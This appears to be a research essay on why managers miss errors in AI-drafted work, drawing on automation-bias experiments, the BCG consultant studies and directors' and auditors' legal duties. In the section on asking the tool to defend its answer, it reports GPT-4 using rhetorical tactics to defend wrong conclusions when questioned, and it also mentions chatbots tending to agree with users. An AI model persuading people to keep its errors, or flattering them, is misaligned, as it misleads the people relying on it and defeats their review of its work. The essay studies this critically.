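*'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) gives the closest description of the manager's job. Tate and Yang, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, held a panel discussion with people from industry. They report that a document's creator used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer about 20 per cent. Now the creator does less than 20 per cent and the reviewer more than 80, because someone with no expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour, which an expert then spends hours correcting.

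These are impressions from a panel, and the shares can make the change in reviewers' workload sound larger than it is. Suppose an analyst used to spend eight hours on a memo and the manager two. If AI cuts the analyst's part to half an hour and the manager still takes two hours, her share of the total time rises from 20 to 80 per cent even though she does no extra work. The stronger points in the account are that reviewers now rewrite as well as check, and that some "let it go" when they can't cope with the volume. Tate and Yang also warn that experts who resign may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI output more and approve it quickly.

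The best-known survey is about "workslop", AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40 per cent of them had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. According to The Decoder, 40 per cent of workslop came from coworkers and 18 per cent went from staff to their managers.

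BetterUp has an interest in these results, since the same page promotes its platform as a way to make AI investments pay off. The survey question is also a problem. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that respondents estimated how much of the work they received seemed AI-generated and was unhelpful, poor or careless. The survey didn't compare this with good AI work or the time AI had saved them. People sent each other bad documents before AI, and Collins suspects that those who now send workslop would have sent something just as bad without AI.

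In AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, one of the survey's own spokespeople, Liebscher, acknowledges that the nearly two hours per incident is about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. BetterUp puts the cost at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people, which is consistent with 40 per cent of them each losing $186 a month. If only 20 of every 116 minutes are due to AI, the extra cost is about $1.5 million. Even this may be too precise, because respondents would have to guess how long they would have spent on a version written without AI.

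A second survey, Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026), compares the time AI saves people with the time they spend checking its output. Executives believe that AI saves them 4.6 hours a week, but they spend 4 hours and 20 minutes checking, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other desk workers save 3.6 hours and spend 3 hours and 50 minutes checking, so they lose 14 minutes. Sapio Research surveyed 400 senior executives and 1,000 other workers in the United States and Britain. Foxit sells PDF and document software and stands to gain if customers decide that their present AI tools leave them too much to check.

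The 16 minutes is a small difference between two much larger guesses. If executives overestimated their savings by 6 per cent, the gain would disappear. Some respondents may also have subtracted checking time before reporting how much time AI saves them, in which case Foxit subtracted it a second time. The checking time itself is a more useful figure. If it is roughly right, executives already spend about a tenth of a 40-hour week checking AI output.

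Foxit also found that 60 per cent of executives are highly confident in AI-generated output, compared with a third of other workers. If the committee members in the sensor example are likewise more confident than the analysts, they may see less need to give the manager more time for checking.

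## Why reviewers miss errors in AI-written work

Reviewers miss some errors because they lack time, but people also miss errors when they have all the time they want. Most research on the reasons comes from cockpits, X-ray screens and psychology laboratories. Researchers have begun to run similar tests with language models, the AI systems that write text, only in the past few years.

### Accepting the machine's answer

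*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is a related failure, in which people stop watching a system closely because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and finds that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that experts are as prone to it as beginners. A manager with 18 memos to check and a full calendar faces similar competing demands.

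*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that usually, but not always, alerted them to problems. When the aid gave no alert, students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students with the aid followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

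The manager could make both mistakes with the sensor memo. She may overlook the expiring customer contract because the AI tool left it out, and she may accept the worldwide growth rate because the tool supplied it. Checking takes her more effort than it took the students, who only had to glance at a gauge, because she has to open a market report or search the data room. But it is her job to doubt the memo, whereas the students had an aid that was meant to relieve them of a task.

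Chatbots can have a similar effect. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

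People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. A second experiment added a 30-second limit, and a third added immediate feedback and a small payment for each right answer.

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers followed, when people consulted the chatbot |
|---|---|
| First: no time limit | 80% |
| Second: no time limit | 75% |
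| Second: 30 seconds per puzzle | 72% |
| Third: no payment or feedback | 80% |
| Third: payment and feedback | 58% |

The time limit made people less accurate overall but hardly changed how often they followed a wrong answer. Payment and feedback helped considerably, though people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. A manager's salary depends on her judgement, but nobody tells her within seconds whether she was right to approve a memo. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much payment alone would help.

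The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. People working alone solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles, and many of them presumably fell for the same tempting answers. With the chatbot, people solved 71 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. The fall from 46 to 31.5 per cent is a better estimate of the damage, though still a large one. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 per cent on average, against 65 without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

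Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred it from people's answers and did not observe how closely people checked the output. Someone who worked through the chatbot's reasoning and missed the flaw counts the same as someone who copied the answer. Both miss the error, but asking for more effort would help only the person who copied. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often, which suggests that ability matters. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often.

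Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. But the puzzles required no business knowledge, and the participants were not reviewing someone else's work. The result applies most directly to an analyst who asks a tool a question and pastes in the reply. Experiments with managers and consultants are a better guide to how a manager would review the resulting memo.

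### When errors are rare

A reviewer who has found nothing wrong for weeks may also miss the next error because she has stopped expecting one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where people searched images for targets, as airport screeners do. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose about fourfold.

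Wolfe has illustrated the effect with X-rays of 20 bags that contain guns and knives, as WBUR (2011) reported. A typical volunteer misses about four of the 20 when they are in a pile of 40 bags, but eight or nine when the pile holds 1,000. The effect can be stronger for very rare items. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

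Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain the effect with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before reporting one. When targets become rare, sensitivity changes little but the criterion rises, so people miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. A manager who behaved like this might notice that 3 per cent growth looks high for Europe and decide that it is probably fine.

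Whether managers behave like this may depend on feedback. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, so people came to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks began to count borderline cases as targets. A manager seldom learns whether a memo she approved was right, so she may be less prone to the effect than laboratory volunteers, or she may start objecting to minor problems. But months without complaints are also a form of feedback, and she may take them as proof that her approvals were sound.

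Other results also limit what the effect can explain. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their answers, which suggests that people press the wrong key out of habit after a long run of empty images. Signing off on a memo is slower, and the manager can withdraw her approval before the committee meets. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses, even among beginners, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

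In the experiment closest to office work, described in *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock asked people to handle emails, a few of which were malicious. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 per cent of the messages than when they were more common. The security company Kaspersky points out that the sample was only 33 students, but the result is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to X-rays.

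Errors can also be rare within a memo even if flawed memos are common. Suppose 30 per cent of memos contain one serious error and each memo contains 60 figures and claims. A manager who reads line by line then finds, on average, only one error in every 200 figures and claims. Her search is arguably harder than an X-ray screener's, because the screener knows what a gun looks like, while she doesn't know what kind of error to expect.

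Adding reviewers may not help a company catch more errors if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When one cell in ten was cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven students missed slightly more. Majority voting increases errors whenever each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. When a quarter of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed a smaller share and voting helped. The lesson for a company is mostly about the voting rule. Three managers who can each stop a memo would catch more flawed memos than three who decide by majority vote, but they would also stop more sound ones.

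### Reading a finished draft

A finished draft affects its reader's judgement even if she doesn't know who or what wrote it, partly because people tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Reber and Schwarz, in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones.

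Print colour is very different from prose style, and those participants had no way to look anything up. But if smooth prose has a similar effect, AI drafting removes a clue that reviewers used to have. Analysts in a hurry used to write clumsy sentences, which helped managers see where to look for errors. A language model can write the paragraph with the wrong growth rate as smoothly as the rest.

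People also remember less of what they read than of what they produce. In *The generation effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf had people either read pairs of related words or supply the second word from its first letter. Later tests showed better memory for the supplied words. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues found a much larger difference with essays. Minutes after writing with ChatGPT, 15 of 18 people could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 who had written without tools. The groups were small, and people can understand an essay without remembering its wording.

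The manager has never written the memos she reviews, so having AI draft them doesn't weaken her memory of them. The analysts used to write them, so they are worse off, and a weaker memory of the draft would make it harder for them to explain a figure such as the 3 per cent growth rate when she asks.

A number in the draft can also pull the reviewer's estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Northcraft and Neale tested this on professionals in *Experts, amateurs, and real estate* (1987). Estate agents toured a house and received a thick packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price. When the listing price was $18,000 higher, the agents' average valuation was about $7,400 higher, or 41 per cent of the difference. Few agents named the listing price among their main considerations.

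This laboratory finding is one of the easier ones to apply to the acquisition memo, because the agents were professionals valuing an asset. Suppose the manager would have valued the sensor maker at €100 million if she had started from the accounts. If the memo's €114 million influenced her as strongly as the listing price influenced the agents, she would arrive at almost €106 million. She would think she had corrected the analysts, but her valuation would still be almost €6 million too high. However, she can recalculate the valuation with a formula, while the agents had no equally simple way to value a house. Anchoring should therefore affect her judgement of the discount rate more than her check of the arithmetic.

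Experiments on AI advice may even understate anchoring. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of them used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically give their own answer before they see the AI's. The manager, by contrast, sees €114 million before she has her own figure.

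### Better AI, weaker reviewers and better approved work

If errors become rare as AI improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, but approved work can still get better. The *residual error rate*, the share of approved outputs that are flawed, depends on three quantities: the base rate of error, b; the *catch rate*, c (the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer detects); and the false-alarm rate, f (the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects).

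She approves two kinds of output. Flawed outputs that she fails to detect make up b(1 − c) of everything she receives, and sound outputs that she accepts make up (1 − b)(1 − f). The residual error rate is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

residual error rate = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, using invented values. In the first case, 10 per cent of outputs are flawed and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the flawed ones. In the second, a better AI tool reduces flawed outputs to 2 per cent, and the reviewer catches only half of them. In both cases, she wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound outputs.

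| Per 1,000 outputs | b = 10%, c = 70% | b = 2%, c = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught | 70 | 10 |
| Flawed outputs approved | 30 | 10 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 45 | 49 |
| Sound outputs approved | 855 | 931 |
| Residual error rate | 3.4% | 1.1% |

The reviewer has become clearly worse at finding flaws, yet a committee that relies on her approval is about a third as likely to receive a flawed memo. Even if she caught nothing in the second case, the error rate in approved memos would be only 2.1 per cent. A low error rate in approved work is therefore poor evidence that review is working, since the rate may be low mostly because the AI makes few errors.

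Review also takes more time for each error it finds. If every check takes four hours, the reviewer spends 57 hours per flaw caught in the first case and 400 in the second. Her objections are also justified less often, since 61 per cent of the outputs she rejects are flawed in the first case but only 17 per cent in the second. An analyst who sees that five out of six objections are mistaken will resist the next one, and the reviewer may respond by objecting less. That would be reasonable when errors are rare, but it would lower the catch rate further.

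A lower share of errors does not always mean fewer errors, as with reverts at the software company. If better AI also triples the number of outputs to 3,000, the reviewer approves 30 flawed ones, as many as she did when the AI was worse. The formula also doesn't account for how serious the errors are. Better tools will probably eliminate wrong sums and invented citations before they eliminate mistakes about what the company needs, so the ten flaws she misses in the second case may be harder to find and more expensive than the 30 in the first.

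### When a reviewer makes good work worse

The formula also treats rejecting a sound memo as harmless. In practice, the manager may insist on a change that is wrong. If a fifth of the 49 sound memos she rejects in the second case come back with a new error, her review creates about ten errors, as many as it removes.

Experiments with older AI systems suggest this risk is real. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

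Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task to begin with. In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The AI helped people, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who knew the subject well seem to have been better at telling when to overrule the AI.

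The experiments in this meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them tested systems far weaker than current ones. With stronger AI, people would be the weaker judge in more tasks, as they were with the fake reviews. An acquisition memo probably involves some tasks that the AI does better and some that the manager does better. A current model may well be better than her at finding a mistake in a long spreadsheet, but she knows more about what her company wants from the purchase. It makes sense for her to overrule the model readily on the company's goals, but to overrule it on spreadsheet errors only when she has evidence.

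Newer studies don't show that people have become good at telling when to overrule AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to a chatbot solved about 51 per cent of puzzles, averaged over its right and wrong answers, which was slightly more than people working alone and about as many as the chatbot itself. Interventions such as showing explanations have had mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention made people's reliance on AI more appropriate, five found that it made it less appropriate and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they reveal little about managers who have reviewed acquisition memos for years.

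## Experiments with managers and consultants who relied on AI analysis

AI can improve or worsen professionals' work, depending on whether its output is correct and whether they notice when it isn't. Three experiments have tested this on tasks that are much more like the sensor memo than puzzles or X-rays are.

### When the tool's answer was wrong

The largest of these experiments took place in 2023 at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), with 758 junior consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that about half of them did a creative task and the rest solved a business problem. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after half an hour of training. The consultants had reason to try hard, because BCG counted the experiment towards their annual bonuses and told managers which consultants had finished in the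 top fifth.

In the creative task, 385 consultants devised a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch. Graders who didn't know which consultants had used AI scored the work from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and training. The consultants with GPT-4 also worked about a quarter faster.

BCG found that the more consultants changed GPT-4's drafts, the lower the quality of their final versions tended to be. This is only a correlation, and consultants may have edited most heavily where the draft was poor. But it suggests that managers who rewrite good memos to show that they have reviewed them may make them worse.

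The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers and BCG designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong on its first attempt.

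| Clothing case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and were wrong more often, but graders rated their recommendations as more coherent. The graders did not know which brand was correct. After adjustment for differences between the consultants, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 for coherence, while correct ones written without AI averaged 6. A manager who judged these recommendations by the quality of the argument would have tended to prefer the wrong ones.

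The training included an example of GPT-4 failing at this kind of reasoning and a warning not to rely on it heavily. But trained consultants did worse than untrained ones, and BCG suggests that the training made them overconfident. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, so the safer conclusion is that a short warning did not help. Ability gave only limited protection, since even the consultants who had done best on an earlier task without AI performed 17 per cent worse on the clothing case when they used GPT-4.

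The case resembles the sensor memo. The decisive facts were in the interviews, just as the expiring customer contract was in the data room, and nothing in the figures showed that anything was missing. But the consultants were doing the analysis themselves, not reviewing someone else's. The fall of 19 percentage points in correct answers, averaged over the two GPT-4 groups, also comes from a single case that the researchers designed so that the AI would get it wrong. The result shows how much harm a wrong AI answer can do, but not how often consultants get one.

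### Asking the tool to defend its answer

A manager who doubts the 3 per cent growth rate might ask the AI tool whether it is right. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants questioned GPT-4 in this way (Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*). The consultants again had to choose a clothing brand for investment. The data probably come from the same experiment, because *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, the same number that used GPT-4 on BCG's clothing case.

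Of these consultants, 72 tried to validate GPT-4's analysis. The researchers logged the conversations, 4,339 prompts in all, and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into the three kinds of appeal in Aristotle's account of rhetoric:

- Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologies that presented an error as minor, and conspicuous step-by-step calculations.
- Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons and precise figures that supported the original answer.
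- Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant, copying his or her language and writing about the work as something "we" were doing.

When a consultant questioned the analysis, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised and offered reassurance but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of all three appeals. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

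The coding describes GPT-4's replies, not their effect on the consultants. The researchers counted figures that support an answer as an appeal to logic whether the answer was right or wrong, so some of what they classified as persuasion would have been a good explanation if the answer had been right. To measure the effect on the consultants, they would need to give some of them a tool that replied neutrally and compare the recommendations. Downes (2026), in a blog post, also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The model's age is a limitation, but the doubt about the answer is less convincing, because about 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI chose the brand the designers intended.

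BCG's results suggest that Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, goes too far when she concludes in Walsh's article that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". She is referring to the practice of relying on a person to check AI output. About 160 of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 gave the right recommendation. If only 72 of them challenged GPT-4 in the chat, almost 90 others must have reached the right answer without doing so, perhaps by reading the interviews themselves or by giving GPT-4 better instructions. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that asking a tool to confirm its own answer is not verification, so the manager would learn more from opening the market report.

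### Recommendations with reasons attached

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how people decide whether to accept an AI's assessment of a proposal. The experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 community screeners reviewed 48 proposals for improving access to health care and decided whether each met the minimum standard for the next round. They made some decisions alone, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written reason for it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of these three ways of working.

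Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal with AI. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a reason. Including a reason made no significant difference for objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts. Experts responded the same way as community screeners.

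This pattern complicates the division of labour in which AI handles the facts and senior people provide the judgement. If the pattern holds for acquisitions, the AI's analysis would influence the manager most when it fluently explains why the sensor maker is a poor strategic fit, and strategic fit is the question the company relies on her to answer.

Agreeing with an AI more often does harm only when the AI is wrong, so the researchers also compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions and found that people did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*,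 reports that a 2026 version of the research found that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. The two versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI, but both found that reasons made people comply more without improving their decisions.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology consultancy's summary of the research, reports that screeners who had seen GPT-4's recommendation made the same decision as it did roughly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who had not. On these figures, seeing the recommendation almost halved disagreement. Overall agreement was about the same whether or not GPT-4 gave reasons, but the reasons made screeners more likely to accept a recommendation to reject, including when the panel thought the proposal deserved to advance.

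Wrongly rejecting a good proposal is an easy mistake to overlook. If the committee decides against buying the sensor maker on a tool's advice and the sensor maker thrives under another owner, the company is unlikely to record the missed profit as an error, whereas a bad purchase will eventually appear in its accounts.

The expert panel is a reasonable but imperfect benchmark, because its members were also predicting which proposals had promise and could have been wrong about some. The screeners were making quick first-round decisions, whereas a manager reviewing one acquisition memo has more time and more to lose, so the experiment is probably a better guide to how people sort a long list of possible targets than to how they approve a purchase.

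De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend withholding the AI's reasons when people screen ideas. This would be bad advice for the sensor memo if it also meant withholding formulas and sources. GPT-4 gave plausible reasons for its recommendations, but those reasons did not show how it had reached them. A live spreadsheet does show how the analysts reached their figure.

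Explanations that contain new information can help, but people do not always want them. In the lending experiments in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations provided new information and made their decisions more accurate. Companies therefore cannot assume that managers will open the formulas and sources they are given.

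### Forecasts of a single share price

The experiment with the most senior participants is also the hardest to interpret. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had about 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Each person looked at a chart of recent prices and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

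In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts were less accurate than its first, while the discussion group's were more accurate.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT made these managers more optimistic about Nvidia, because there were many of them and the researchers assigned them to groups at random. It is much weaker evidence about which method produces better forecasts. Suppose both groups began with an average forecast of $150 and ended at $155.11 for the ChatGPT group and $147.80 for the discussion group. The ChatGPT group's average would be closer if the share ended the month above the midpoint of about $151.46, and the discussion group's would be closer if it ended below.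 One good or bad month for Nvidia could therefore reverse the result, regardless of how well either group reasoned.

To solve this problem, the researchers would need forecasts of many shares, over periods when prices fell as well as periods when they rose. More participants would not be enough, because even 3,000 managers would only show more precisely how far each method moved the forecasts, and there would still be only one price to compare them with.

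The measure of confidence is also indirect. The researchers counted a forecast with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, and such forecasts became more common after people used ChatGPT and less common after discussion. A manager who writes $152.37 may be more certain than one who writes $150, or she may have copied the figure from ChatGPT's reply. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of missing a discussion with colleagues, either. A company can use both ChatGPT and discussion, as Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend.

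Other evidence makes it less likely that the optimism was specific to one share. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by giving them past returns and price charts and asking them to forecast short-term returns. The models were too optimistic and gave too much weight to recent performance, and changing the instructions did little to correct that weighting. However, when the researchers asked for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, the models' ranges were better calibrated than those people give in surveys. An executive who asks a tool for one number may therefore miss its more useful output. For the sensor maker, the manager could ask for a range of growth rates and see how much of it lies below the 2.7 per cent that the price requires.

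### What a newer model would change

The BCG and MIT Solve experiments used GPT-4, and the ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data. Findings about these tools' errors may not apply to current tools. A newer model might choose the right clothing brand on the first attempt, and one with access to the news would not have to rely on old prices.

Models also differ in how they respond to criticism, but a more agreeable model would not necessarily be better. De Freitas and colleagues note that chatbots probably tend to go along with the user. A tool that gives in to every objection is as uninformative as one that never gives in, because neither tool's reply depends on whether the manager is right.

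Other findings depend more on how people behave. Consultants spent less time on the clothing case when they had AI, graders gave high marks to well-argued wrong answers, and experts were more willing to accept a judgement that came with a reason. These effects can occur without a weak model, and they fit older research on automation with far simpler machines. A better model could make the problem worse in the cases it still gets wrong, because its arguments would be more convincing.

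The harm from this deference depends on how often the tool is right. If a newer model solved cases like the clothing one more than 84 per cent of the time, consultants who accepted its answers would do better than those who worked alone.

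## Who answers for a missed error under current law and professional rules

The people who prepare, approve and act on an AI tool's work must answer for its errors, because the tool has no job, money or licence to lose. Most of the rules behind this duty are older than generative AI, which has changed how they apply much more than what they require. The strictest rules cover published accounts, audits, banks and decisions about individuals, and they largely don't apply to a private acquisition memo.

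### From the analysts to the board

The analysts and the manager answer mainly to their employer. If the company overpays for the sensor maker because the manager didn't notice that the growth rate was wrong, it can discipline or dismiss her. But employers rarely sue staff over an honest mistake, so the company usually bears the loss. The manager owes reasonable care whether or not the analysts used AI, but their use of it may change what counts as reasonable, because a manager who knows that AI tools invent sources has more reason to open the sources cited.

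The directors who approve a purchase owe the company a duty of care. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, courts generally find a breach only if the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects a director who relies in good faith on a report from the company's officers or employees. The same protection applies to reliance on outside advisers if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise.

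This protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who did not know the essential terms of the agreement, and they had seen no written valuation. Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies do so. So directors who bought the sensor maker based on a careless memo would probably pay no damages unless they had acted in bad faith, for instance by approving figures they knew nobody had checked.

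A director who relies on the manager's AI-drafted memo is still relying on a report from an employee, which section 141(e) covers. But the section's wording offers no obvious protection to a director who pastes the board papers into a chatbot and votes on its summary, because a chatbot is neither an employee nor an adviser. The section also applies only to directors, so executives who sit on the committee but not on the board cannot use it.

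Under section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act, a court presumes that directors' reliance on a report was reasonable only if they acted in good faith and independently assessed the information in light of what they knew about the company. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved accounts that listed more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The company's staff and its auditor had also missed the mistake. The Federal Court still held the directors in breach of their duties, because they knew about the debts and should have noticed the mistake when they read the accounts.

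The same reasoning would apply to AI-drafted board papers. A director who knew that the sensor maker's largest contract was about to expire could hardly rely on a memo that omitted this fact, however many people had approved the memo.

### Accounts and audits

Executives have a more specific duty when a company publishes its accounts. Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

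An executive who honestly misses an AI tool's error does not commit that crime, because guilt depends on what she knew. The statement about controls puts her at greater risk. If the finance team drafts forecasts with AI and nobody tests them, the controls may be inadequate even in a quarter when every forecast is sound.

Nobody certifies the sensor memo, but its figures could end up in the accounts. After the purchase, the company would record as goodwill whatever it paid above the value of the target's identifiable net assets, and later test whether that goodwill had lost value. That test needs a growth forecast, and a busy finance team could easily take the 3 per cent from the memo.

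The company's auditor then checks the accounts. US standards make the engagement partner, the person who leads the audit, responsible for supervising the team and reviewing its work. The partner must establish whether the team did the work and whether the results support its conclusions, and should review more closely where the risk is higher or the staff are less experienced. The working papers must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor from outside the team to follow. They must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when, whereas the sensor memo needs only the manager's name and a date. A second senior auditor, who did not work on the audit, has to approve the audit report before the firm issues it.

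These duties apply to AI-assisted work as they do to any other. The international standard on audit quality, ISA 220 (Revised), lists automation bias among the threats to an auditor's scepticism. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on using and documenting AI in audits. Auditing has some of the most detailed review rules of any profession, but the regulator reported at the same time that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

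### Senior managers in finance and the new US guidance for banks

British financial firms must give each senior manager a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her, but it must prove that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Abarca had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system.

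The case did not involve AI, but a senior manager who relies on an AI tool to confirm its own analysis would be in a similar position. What counts as reasonable steps with AI is still unsettled. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main financial regulator, to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need.

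In the United States, regulators have moved generative AI outside their most detailed guidance on checking models. From 2011, they expected banks to subject their lending and risk models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who were independent of the model's builders and had enough influence to get the model changed. The manager who reviews the sensor memo would only partly fit that description, because she is independent of the tool but in charge of the analysts who used it.

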